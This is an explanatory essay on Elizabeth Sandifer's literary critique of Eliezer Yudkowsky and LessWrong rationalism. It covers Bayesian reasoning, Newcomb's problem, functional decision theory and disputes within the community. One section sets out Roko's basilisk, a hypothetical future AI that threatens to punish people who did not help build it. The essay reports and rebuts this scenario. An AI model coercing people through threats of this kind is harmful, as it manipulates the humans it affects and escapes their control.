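# Elizabeth Sandifer's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong rationalism

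## Sandifer, Yudkowsky and the book that connects them

Elizabeth Sandifer is a critic who reads Eliezer Yudkowsky's work as a literary scholar would read a poem or a novel, and she finds a religion in it. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence (AI), founded the online forum LessWrong in 2009. Members of the movement around it, LessWrong rationalism, aim to reason better and worry about advanced AI. Sandifer put her view of them most bluntly in an interview with the magazine Current Affairs, *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022), where she said that they want to build "a god AI that will reincarnate them on a hard drive". Her long treatment of Yudkowsky is the title essay of her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which backers could read in 2016 and went on general sale in 2017.

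Sandifer trained in the humanities and left academia. New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge, which hosted her for a book talk in 2022, introduced the book as the work of "a failed humanities academic turned blogger", a description in her own style. She lives in Ithaca, New York, and runs Eruditorum Press, a website and small imprint for criticism. Before the book she was best known for *TARDIS Eruditorum*, a long critical history of the television series *Doctor Who*. In *Saturday Waffling (March 22nd, 2014)* she said she had kept up three instalments a week for three years. She had also written about the far right. *Guided by the Beauty of Their Weapons*, her collection of work from 2015, opens with an essay on the far-right science fiction writer Vox Day.

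Sandifer has no background in computing, and wrote in 2016 that computer science is "hella outside my lane". Her expertise is in working out what genre a piece of writing belongs to and what its author keeps avoiding. A good reading of Yudkowsky's prose won't settle whether a superhuman machine is possible or how one would behave.

### How the book came about

Sandifer started writing the book without having planned to. Her first reader and editor was her friend David Gerard, who begged to see the draft and then spent six months researching, editing and copyediting it, as he wrote on his blog on 1 May 2016. Gerard knew LessWrong well and opposed it. He was the main author of RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk, the LessWrong thought experiment in the book's title. Sandifer calls RationalWiki largely hostile to Yudkowsky.

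Sandifer published excerpts from the book on Eruditorum Press in April and May 2016. She paid for it through Kickstarter, where readers pledge money in advance. The campaign opened at the start of May and raised about $3,000 in its first eighteen hours, around $11,750 by 28 May, and more than $13,000 by the end of its last day. It had more backers than any of her previous campaigns. As the total rose, she promised further essays, including pieces on Donald Trump, the Gamergate harassment campaign in video games, the Austrian school of economics, and feminists hostile to trans people. The 2017 edition collects seven essays, and the title essay is the one that deals with Yudkowsky. That essay is book-length and has no formal chapters, though Sandifer counts seven "quasi-chapters" marked by epigraphs.

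The essay starts from the premise "let us assume that we are fucked", and the collection is about how the political left should respond to defeats that may be literally apocalyptic, which makes it an odd book to argue with. Sandifer collects arguments against her subjects and adds some of her own, but she says she was not trying to write a comprehensive refutation of anyone. She thought such refutations already existed, and hers were only part of "a grander and more oblique design". The publicity that Gerard quoted describes the three main figures as a loosely stitched foundation for a philosophical structure built from, among other things, the poet John Milton, the horror writer Thomas Ligotti and the television series *Hannibal*. A reader who wants a point-by-point case against Yudkowsky has to extract it from this material.

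### Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land

Yudkowsky came to public notice as a blogger. According to the EA Forum's short history of LessWrong, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors to the group blog Overcoming Bias when it opened in November 2006, and in 2009 he started LessWrong with his posts from it. Around 2013 he turned mainly to fan fiction. By 2015 activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, and it recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017. Sandifer therefore wrote about LessWrong near its lowest point, and largely about what it had been a few years earlier.

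Mencius Moldbug is the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer from the San Francisco Bay Area who founded neoreaction, an anti-democratic far-right movement that grew up online. Moldbug wanted to abolish elections and run states as companies, each under a chief executive with the powers of an absolute monarch, whom no one except perhaps a board of directors could dismiss. He blamed the leftward drift of politics on the press, the universities and the civil service, which he collectively called the Cathedral. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Moldbug Sold Out* that the early Moldbug expected an ordinary populist dictatorship to end in disaster and designed safeguards against it.

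Sandifer's treatment of Moldbug in the first excerpt is typical of her method. She searched the million-odd words he published and found 113 uses of Marx's name, including "Marxism" used as a term of abuse, against 469 of Hitler's. None of the 113 appears in the essay where he sets out to prove that America is a communist country. She argues that Moldbug keeps asking questions much like Marx's while putting off the confrontation with Marx that his own system needs. She jokes that he is a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star. Literary critics are good at finding this kind of evidence of what a writer avoids, though it doesn't show that Moldbug is wrong about anything.

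Nick Land is a British philosopher who in the 1990s belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group loosely attached to the University of Warwick. He resigned from Warwick in 1997, moved to China and turned to the political right. His essay *The Dark Enlightenment*, mostly a summary of Moldbug with commentary, gave neoreaction its other name. Sandifer sees Moldbug as a utopian at heart and Land as a pessimist who finds him useful. She adds that nobody is quite sure whether Land is serious.

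Sandifer groups Yudkowsky with these two partly because the rationalist and neoreactionary circles overlapped online. But in the third excerpt she calls a shared "technophilic cyberpunk aesthetic" the fundamental connection. She reads all three men as drawn to the idea of getting inside a mind and turning its own systems against it, as a hacker does with a computer. She does not use this shared taste in imagery as evidence of shared politics, and it would be weak evidence.

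Some readers accused Sandifer of smearing rationalism by association, and Yudkowsky himself raised the same worry when news of the book first spread. She answered in May 2016 with *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which states "with absolute explicitness" that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary, that he repudiates the philosophy and that he has been hostile to its worst beliefs. She apologised in case she had ever suggested otherwise and offered to change the text. She also noted that the book includes the anticolonial thinker Frantz Fanon, and that nobody takes this to mean Land is black.

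In 2016 Sandifer wrote that she included Yudkowsky because he was a crackpot, and she likes crackpots, and because she needed "someone who wasn't evil". In her view, Moldbug's philosophy was indefensible and Land was playing the supervillain, while Yudkowsky was wrong, sometimes in ways that deserved condemnation, but still "one of the good guys". She compared him to Ned Stark, the honourable lord in *Game of Thrones* who is beheaded. By 2022 her tone had hardened. After talking about Yarvin, Yudkowsky and Alexander in the Current Affairs interview, she called the people she had been describing "very, very evil" and made no exception for Yudkowsky. But she said this on a podcast, mostly while discussing Yarvin and his influence, so her written statement from 2016 is the better guide to what the essay was meant to do.

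### The ideas Sandifer reads

The Sequences are essays on reasoning, science, ethics and AI that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, arranged by theme to be read in order. They later came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), and are the closest thing the movement has to founding texts. Much of their advice is about explanations that feel like knowledge but aren't. Yudkowsky gives an example in a related essay, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. A teacher shows physics students a metal plate beside a hot radiator, with the near side cool and the far side warm. The students suggest air currents or odd patterns in the metal, but the teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. Their theories could have accounted for any result, so they were worthless, and a good reasoner would have noticed their own confusion.

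Underneath this advice lies Bayesianism, the view that people should hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. The theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall chance of seeing it. Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with a medical test in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of the cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of the healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

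Most doctors, Yudkowsky reports, say between 70% and 80%, and only around 15% of them get it right. The answer is easier to see with whole people. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, about 950 also test positive. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real, and 80 divided by 1,030 is about 7.8%. The formula gives the same figure:

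(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The doctors' usual mistake is to forget how rare the disease was to begin with. A positive result adjusts the initial 1% probability rather than replacing it, in this case raising it to nearly 8%.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but Bayesianism also asks people to treat all their beliefs this way, including beliefs about things that have never happened. In the cancer case, the three input numbers can come from studies of patients. For a question like "will machines surpass us this century?" there are no earlier cases to count, so somebody has to supply the prior by judgement. Yudkowsky jokes about this ("Where do priors originally come from? Never ask that question."), then answers that priors are true or false like any other claim and that people can check them against reality. Checking works well for breast cancer but helps much less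 with an event that can only happen once. He admits in *A Technical Explanation* that not all Bayesian researchers agree with his larger claims about rationality, "At least, not yet".

In practice, Yudkowsky asks for calibration. If you call yourself 98% sure of a hundred similar and independent things, you should turn out to be wrong about twice. He scores such guesses by taking the logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. If you gave it zero, your score is minus infinity, so a careful reasoner never claims complete certainty about anything. Yudkowsky explains the rule through a joke religion, "Bayesianity", in which the mathematician Laplace meets the dead and multiplies together every probability they assigned in life. He drops the joke a few paragraphs later. Although joking about a religion is not the same as having one, Sandifer was evidently not the first to notice that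 this material lends itself to religious language.

The same passage briefly brings in AI, in an example about how sure you should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow. Yudkowsky writes that if you think it 50% likely that within ten years an AI in somebody's basement will improve itself to superintelligence, secretly develop nanotechnology and take the Sun apart, you should be 99.98% confident that the Sun will rise on any given morning. The example is playful, but it illustrates the danger he sees in AI: a program that is good at improving programs works on itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, and people have no time to respond.

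The Singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people would transform the world faster than people can follow. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early name for the only outcome he thought acceptable, a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for people. He did not expect intelligence alone to make an AI friendly. In his best-known line on the subject, which Sandifer admires as science fiction, the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Someone would have to work out the right goals and build them in before the machine became too powerful to correct.

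In Yudkowsky's view, people who learn to reason well will see that superhuman AI is coming, and that making it friendly is therefore more urgent than almost any other task. A friendly AI far more intelligent than humans might defeat ageing or run people as software, so that those who survive until it arrives could live indefinitely. Yudkowsky also favours cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them, and Sandifer reports that he calls people who decline it "deathists".

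The later steps deserve much less confidence than the first. Bayes' theorem is proven mathematics, superhuman AI is a forecast, and living indefinitely is a hope that depends both on that forecast and on making the AI friendly. Someone can accept the cancer calculation and still reject everything after it. Sandifer objects to the later steps, where a method for correcting beliefs becomes a story about the end of the world and who survives it. In 2010, a LessWrong user combined that story with Yudkowsky's theory of how to choose when someone can predict your choice. The result was Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes those who knew of it and did not help to build it.

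## Sandifer's case that Yudkowsky's AI theory works as a religion

### The horror reading

Sandifer prefers to grant Yudkowsky's premises and follow them, by his own methods, to the conclusion he would most dread. She rarely tries to show that one is false. In her third excerpt on Eruditorum Press, she finds a taste for hacking minds in Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land. She describes her horror reading and several related techniques as the same kind of hacking, or "conceptual infiltration".

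The related techniques come from several sources. "Pwning" is gamers' slang for crushing an opponent. Moldbug used it in his essay "How Dawkins Got Pwned", where he uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's own idea of memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind, to argue that a parasitic cluster of them has captured Dawkins. Sandifer's "monstrous offspring" echo the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who said that his books on earlier philosophers gave them monstrous children. Her "Satanic inversions" recall William Blake, who thought that Milton was on the Devil's side in *Paradise Lost* without knowing it. She also draws on Eugene Thacker, an American philosopher who reads philosophy as if it were horror fiction. In *Comics Reviews (April 20th, 2016)* she called him "a significant figure" in the book.

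In *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, a passage published by Eruditorum Press, Sandifer describes the structure of such a reading. It starts with a "yes", a principle the thinker accepts but is fleeing from. A series of "nos" follows as he refuses one consequence after another, until a second "yes", a consequence he can't refuse, interrupts them. She finds it least interesting to jump straight to the most dramatic refusal, as she thinks neoreactionaries do.

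Part of this is ordinary logic. If a conclusion follows from what someone believes and he can't accept it, he has to give up at least one of those beliefs. The reading doesn't show which belief he should drop, or that he secretly holds the conclusion. It also works as an argument only where each step follows from the one before, and Sandifer often moves between images that merely resemble each other. The resemblance can explain why an idea attracts people, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept the next step.

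Critics can use the technique on anyone, including Sandifer. The Tumblr user psybersecurity answered the book with a post titled "Pwning Sandifer". In *Basilisk a Reaction*, her round-up of early responses, Sandifer called the post a middling deconstruction but very good for a first attempt.

### Newcomb's problem

The main example of the method applied to Yudkowsky is the fifth excerpt on Eruditorum Press, which Sandifer thought might be her favourite. It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a being that can perfectly predict what people do offers someone two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has already predicted the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone.

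| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever column is true. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, adds a subtler argument in which an imaginary friend has looked inside the opaque box. You know in advance that you would want both boxes if you had the friend's information, whatever it was. Yet people who take both boxes get $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box get $1 million.

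Yudkowsky's answer is timeless decision theory. It treats the prediction and the choice as two runs of one computation, roughly "does this person take one box or two?" Two calculators given the same sum will show the same result, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky holds that you should likewise choose as if you were setting the computation's output wherever it runs, including in the predictor's head. The output "one box" comes with a million dollars, so you should take one box.

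Sandifer explains the theory fairly, but she thinks a simpler solution to the puzzle is to dismiss beings who predict people perfectly as a silly idea. She argues that Yudkowsky can't do this because he wants a future AI to bring him back as a perfect simulation.

But the puzzle doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. The expected winnings are then:

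One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Taking one box does better on average when 1,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. So the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. At 60%, which a friend who knows you well might manage, taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $401,000.

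Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it would bring about, reject this calculation. They argue that the money is already in the box or it isn't. If q is the probability that it is there, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, so taking both is better for every value of q. Your choice may be evidence about q, but it can't change it. The 50.05% figure therefore doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, but it does show that someone who neither believes in perfect predictors nor hopes to live on inside a computer can still have trouble with Newcomb's problem.

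Sandifer's account of why Yudkowsky cares about the puzzle also differs from the one in LessWrong's article on Roko's basilisk, which traces his interest in decision theory to the problem of controlling AI. He argued that people who don't understand how a machine ought to decide risk building one whose behaviour they can't foresee. In the excerpt, Sandifer quotes nothing from Yudkowsky to support her account.

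### From the predictor to God

Sandifer then asks what it would be like to live by timeless decision theory. She argues that a person who follows it turns free will into "a sort of self-prediction", seeing themselves both as the one deciding and as an outsider who examines how they decide. Someone who took the theory as a whole way of life would, she says, live in "a self-imposed panopticon". The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any moment, without the inmates knowing when. Sandifer imagines the follower wondering what the Predictor thinks of their shoes, their job and their sexual tastes.

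She identifies this state with dual consciousness, a term she takes from Frantz Fanon. Fanon, a psychiatrist from the French colony of Martinique, wrote in *Black Skin, White Masks* that "the black man has two dimensions", one among other black people and one performed for white people. Sandifer traces the idea to the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote of always seeing oneself through the eyes of a contemptuous world. She notes that Fanon stressed the performance, whereas Du Bois had stressed being looked at.

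Sandifer acknowledges that for Fanon the condition was a constant oppression. She asks whether a better form of it could exist without colonial rule, as part of a larger attempt to imagine what white people might become if another culture took over theirs. She concludes that it could and that Yudkowsky is the best example in the book so far, which makes the comparison partly a compliment.

Sandifer writes that the usual relationship between a person and "a Miltonian God" looks a lot like dual consciousness, and that religion, like race, rests on metaphysics and mythology. In her argument, Yudkowsky's future AI takes God's place. It offers people eternal life because it predicts them well enough to rebuild them as simulations. On this reading, Yudkowsky worked out timeless decision theory to be "in constant communion" with the machine he hopes to live on. The theory, which started from a puzzle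 about boxes, thus gains an eschatology, a doctrine of the last things. Sandifer concludes that people who adopt it swap one illusion, free will, for another, a Predictor who is always with them.

Sandifer's parallel with Milton is better than her brief mention of it suggests. In Book III of *Paradise Lost*, God foresees that Adam and Eve will disobey him and insists that his foreknowledge did not make them do it. Newcomb's predictor likewise knows what a person will choose and has already arranged the consequences, but leaves them free to choose. Theologians worried about how foreknowledge fits with free choice for centuries before decision theorists did, and it was perceptive of Sandifer to recognize the same question in Newcomb's problem.

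The step through Fanon is weaker. The black man Fanon describes has an inner self and a performed self, and the performance can fool the people watching. Acting like a person who takes one box and then taking two won't win the million from a good predictor, because it responds to what you will actually do. The predictor is therefore more like a God who sees into the heart than like the white society Fanon described, so Sandifer could have gone straight from the predictor to God. Seeing oneself from outside also isn't unique to religion. A reader commented under the excerpt that her description closely matched their own experience of avoidant personality disorder.

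A religious believer would hardly recognise the predictor as a companion. In the puzzle, it guesses one choice, fills a box accordingly, and has nothing left to do by the time the person chooses. It gives no commands, hears no prayers, and doesn't mind what anyone decides. Timeless decision theory also doesn't require people to imagine a predictor where there isn't one. If nothing depends on a prediction of which shoes you will buy, the theory recommends buying the ones you like, as any other theory would. Sandifer gets her panopticon by applying a rule for unusual cases to every moment of a life.

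### What else the theory does

Sandifer claims that the theory's "only real virtue" over its rivals is that it has just one correct answer to Newcomb's problem. That would be a very small advantage, since causal decision theory also gives one answer (take both boxes), and so does evidential decision theory, which picks whichever act would be the best news and therefore takes one box. Each of these two theories does badly in some cases, and Yudkowsky wanted a single rule that does well across those cases.

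One of these is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. In the example from LessWrong's article, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. An exact copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because defecting pays more against any fixed move by the other player, so both copies end up with $1.

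The smoking lesion is a problem for evidential decision theory instead. In this thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so under evidential decision theory you should abstain. But abstaining has no effect on the lesion, so you would only miss the pleasure of smoking.

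Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the successor to timeless decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Nate Soares was Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works on AI. Their rule is to treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. They also discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town, when he will no longer have any reason to.

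| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | don't pay | don't pay | pay |

The last column gives the case for the theory, and none of it involves immortality. Sandifer wrote before the 2017 paper came out, but the prisoner's dilemma was already part of the case for the earlier theory.

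Functional decision theory may still be wrong, even though it does better than Sandifer allows. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that many rationalists take the theory very seriously and that academic decision theorists do not. Schwarz refereed the paper presenting the theory for a philosophy journal and asked for major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

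Another of his cases concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist. Following the theory therefore means having children and being miserable. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, one reader accepts this and counts having the children as the winning choice.

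Schwarz's technical objection is more damaging than the complaint that perfect predictors are silly, and it doesn't depend on any view about Yudkowsky's religious longings. Comparing two acts under the theory requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give. That is like asking what would follow if 7 were an even number. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, and Schwarz knows of no good account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves identify this as the main open question.

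### Roko's basilisk

Sandifer says the predictor's constant presence is why timeless decision theory "leads to Roko's Basilisk", an argument that the LessWrong user Roko posted in July 2010. The argument is itself close to a horror reading. Roko started from Yudkowsky's decision theory and proposed goal for a Friendly AI, and derived a result that Yudkowsky would hate.

The goal was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. An AI with this goal would do enormous good, so it would want to exist as early as possible. It can't reach back in time, but if people in the past can predict that it will punish those who didn't help, some may help out of fear, just as the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on a choice that comes later. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore punish people who knew about the risks to humanity's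 survival and didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would single out those who had thought about this very argument, since they were best placed to predict the punishment. The argument is named after the basilisk because that creature kills whoever looks at it.

Yudkowsky replied furiously, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Four years later he explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some other version of the idea might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. This explanation deserves some caution because it came after four years of ridicule, but his original comment largely supports it. In that comment he advised people to ignore all such blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough about a future AI for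 the threat to work. He did take seriously the idea that thinking about such a machine in enough detail could give it a motive to carry out the threat.

The same comment fits poorly with Sandifer's picture of constant communion with an imagined machine, because Yudkowsky was advising nearly the opposite. Roko's scheme involved "acausal trade", a bargain between parties who can't communicate and who each act on a prediction of the other. Yudkowsky told his readers to leave any worthwhile trade of this kind to a Friendly AI, and not to think about distant blackmailers in detail.

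In the 2022 interview with Current Affairs, Sandifer said that Roko had "basically" reinvented Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the stakes are so high if he exists. The two arguments are alike in that a vast punishment is supposed to outweigh the small chance that it will ever come. But Pascal wanted to lead his reader to religion, while Roko, as *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out, argued that people should avoid building an AI of this kind. When another user said that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the door of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

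Roko's AI also differs from Pascal's God, who exists or doesn't regardless of what the gambler does and needs no incentive to judge anyone. The AI would need a reason to punish people, and LessWrong's reply is that it wouldn't have one. Once the AI exists, torturing people for what they failed to do years earlier uses up resources and can't change the past. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out, and people who understand this have no reason to believe it. Followers of functional decision theory refuse to pay blackmailers, a policy Schwarz calls insane. That policy would also protect them here, because threatening someone who never gives in is pointless. LessWrong's article concedes that nobody has formally proved which theories of this family can resist blackmail. Still, Roko needed to show that his conclusion followed from Yudkowsky's premises, and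 he didn't.

The article says that LessWrong's users generally rejected the argument at the time, and it quotes the writer Gwern's report that only a few seemed to take it very seriously. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea. LessWrong has an interest in playing the affair down, and the article admits that the ban made it hard to collect good information. But it notes that outside accounts of widespread fear offer no evidence beyond the ban itself.

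Sandifer has given conflicting accounts of how people reacted to the basilisk. In her May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, she wrote that it "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" and that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in it. She valued the story, above all his outburst. In 2022 she told Current Affairs that the "AI cultists", broadly speaking, had "an epic meltdown-panic attack", and that Yudkowsky had screamed that talking about the evil AI "brings it into existence". Yudkowsky did write in capital letters, but his stated fear was that thinking about such an AI in detail would give it a motive for blackmail, not that talking about it would create it. Her 2016 version fits the evidence much better. In the same post she said that the basilisk is "not a major tenet of rationalism", so it can't provide much support for the case that Yudkowsky's theory is a religion. That case has to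 rest more on the hope that a friendly AI will let people live indefinitely, which Yudkowsky does hold.

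## Sandifer's charges against the rationalist community, and the replies

### False certainty

Sandifer also objects to how rationalists behave now, apart from their hopes for a future AI. In the 2022 interview with Current Affairs, she said that they believe themselves infallible "on a collective level", even if not individually. She said Yudkowsky flatters them by teaching that they can avoid all mistakes if they use "his one weird trick for thinking rationally". She didn't name the trick, but Bayesianism is the obvious candidate.

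This misdescribes what Yudkowsky teaches. In *Infinite Certainty*, one of the Sequences, he refuses to give even 2 + 2 = 4 a probability of exactly 1. By his standard, even 99.9999% confidence means making a million such claims with about one mistake, which would take nearly a year at one claim every twenty seconds, sixteen hours a day. He also admits mistakes. In his preface to the collected Sequences, quoted in the EA Forum post *Rationality from AI to Zombies was released today*, he mentions "a large number of things I did completely wrong" and adds that seeing no such mistakes would mean he had learned nothing since.

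But Sandifer said that rationalists "functionally" believe this, so her charge is about conduct, and people who often say they might be wrong can still act as if they never are. Bayesian reasoning also makes the charge more plausible about a group than about a person. Suppose ten people each get a type of yes-or-no question right 80% of the time. If they reach the same answer independently, each person's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by four (0.8 / 0.2). Starting from even odds, the result is 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. If all ten took the answer from the same essay, they count as only one opinion, and the odds are 4 to 1. Members of a community who have all read the same founding texts could each be modest and still put far too much weight on their agreement. Sandifer gave no evidence in the interview that rationalists make this mistake, but *Infinite Certainty* doesn't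 rule it out.

The evidence about conduct is mixed. Scott Alexander, the best-known rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, keeps a public list of his mistakes. Alexandros Marinos, who has criticised Alexander's writing on ivermectin, a drug some people promoted as a Covid treatment, counted 57 entries in the list. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex*, a hostile post on the Miniver blog (2024), quotes Marinos at length. It also quotes a correction in which Alexander admits he had suggested that an Israeli research team hid its main result because it was negative. The result was positive, and the team had put it in the abstract.

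Marinos says that this correction took him almost a year to get, and that two mislabelled charts he reported in February 2023 were still uncorrected more than a year later. A writer who thought himself infallible wouldn't keep a list of his errors, but critics can fairly judge him by how hard it is to get one added.

### Authority without credentials

In her broadest complaint about expertise, quoted on the Miniver blog, Sandifer describes LessWrong as almost entirely hobbyists trying to reinvent academic disciplines from scratch. She grants that they sometimes frame a question that wouldn't have occurred to an expert, but says they mostly fall into errors that experts documented long ago, and then refuse to admit it.

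She is blunter about Yudkowsky himself. She told Current Affairs that he has no computer science qualifications, has never built an AI, doesn't understand how AI works on a technical level and, to the best of her knowledge, can't code. She is right about the qualifications, since Yudkowsky taught himself and attended neither high school nor university. The remark about coding is doubtful, because in 2001 he published a design for a programming language called Flare, and designing a language takes some understanding of programming. His institute took up Flare as an open-source project and later abandoned it.

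In 2016 Sandifer wrote on Eruditorum Press that Yudkowsky had "literally no significant accomplishments in the field of artificial intelligence". That is fair if the field means building systems that work. His own work is on what goals a powerful AI should have and how it should make decisions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his idea of Friendly AI in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and credit him with raising a problem. That is an accomplishment of a kind, though much smaller than solving it.

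Credentials matter most where readers can't check an argument for themselves. Anyone with patience can work through Newcomb's problem and judge Yudkowsky's answer, but few readers can check his forecasts of how a superhuman machine would behave, so they are entitled to ask why they should trust him.

Yudkowsky's decision theory is a reasonable test of the charge about hobbyists, because Schwarz, an academic philosopher, examined it closely. Schwarz's technical objection concerns reasoning from impossible suppositions, a weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge themselves.

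The blurb for Sandifer's book, from Eruditorum Press, calls Yudkowsky a "crank AI scholar" who thinks that keeping his science fiction ideas from coming true matters more than preventing malaria. Sandifer also questioned his authority in her 2016 post, writing that "a major charity watchdog" had evaluated his institute and declared that donating to it "would likely cause active harm" to its mission.

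The watchdog was GiveWell, best known for recommending charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poor countries. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky posted his assessment on LessWrong in May 2012. He declined to recommend the institute, then called the Singularity Institute, and saw no particular evidence that its staff were suited to their chosen task. He thought they had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that would work out answers and leave people to act on them. He also thought at the time that an AI catastrophe would become more likely if people accepted the institute's arguments. Sandifer's summary is close to his assessment but states it more firmly than he did.

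Sandifer left out how the rationalists responded to Karnofsky's post. LessWrong's readers voted it up until it was among the most popular posts in the forum's history, which suggests that they don't think themselves collectively infallible.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about how much the risks from AI matter. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 and another $3.75 million in 2017. The first grant came a few months after Sandifer's post, so she could hardly have mentioned it, but anyone who repeats her point now should mention it. The grants only partly vindicate the institute. When Open Philanthropy made the first one, it had strong reservations about the institute's research but thought the work might turn out to be valuable.

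### Prose that hides weak argument

Sandifer directs her argument about style at Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex became Astral Codex Ten. In February 2021 the New York Times published a critical article about the blog and its readers, and a long argument followed. *The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, lists Sandifer among the writers who sided with the newspaper.

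Sandifer's essay on Scott Alexander is called *The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing: The Scott Alexander Method*. In its thesis paragraph, which the Miniver blog reproduces, she says that he is good at making readers feel intelligent, as if they were thinking at length about serious issues, but that he says very little from moment to moment. She argues that his small bad arguments add up to banality at best and "something deeply destructive" at worst, and that he writes long posts on purpose, so that critics will struggle to find a "smoking gun" in them. She treats his prose as typical of a larger style. Han also discusses rationalist writing as a genre in *Rat Traps*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

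This is the charge Sandifer is best qualified to make. Readers do mistake length for rigour, and a long essay can wear down a reader who would have rejected the same argument in a paragraph. Alexander's account of how he works partly supports her. He says a post takes him a couple of hours and wonders why other people are so slow when writing isn't that different from speech. The Miniver post describes this as an admission that he doesn't write carefully. He admitted only to writing fast, but a couple of hours isn't long to research and check an essay of several thousand words.

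There is less support for the idea that Alexander writes at length to hide things. In *Nonfiction Writing Advice*, he tells other writers to use short paragraphs and divide long posts into numbered sections because, he says, nobody likes walls of text. He cites his Anti-Reactionary FAQ, a rebuttal of neoreaction, as an example. A sceptic could reply that this only makes a weak argument easier to accept, but numbered sections also make the argument easier to find, quote and attack.

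Alexander's worst lapses aren't always in beige prose, either. The journalist Kevin Drum compared two things Alexander had written about the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that approves medicines. In one place, its staff "usually carry out their mandate well". In another, the agency does something stupid and destructive "every single hour of every single day". Drum couldn't see how one person could hold both views, and it is hard to disagree with him. But the second statement is loud and quotable, the opposite of a weak claim buried in bland prose.

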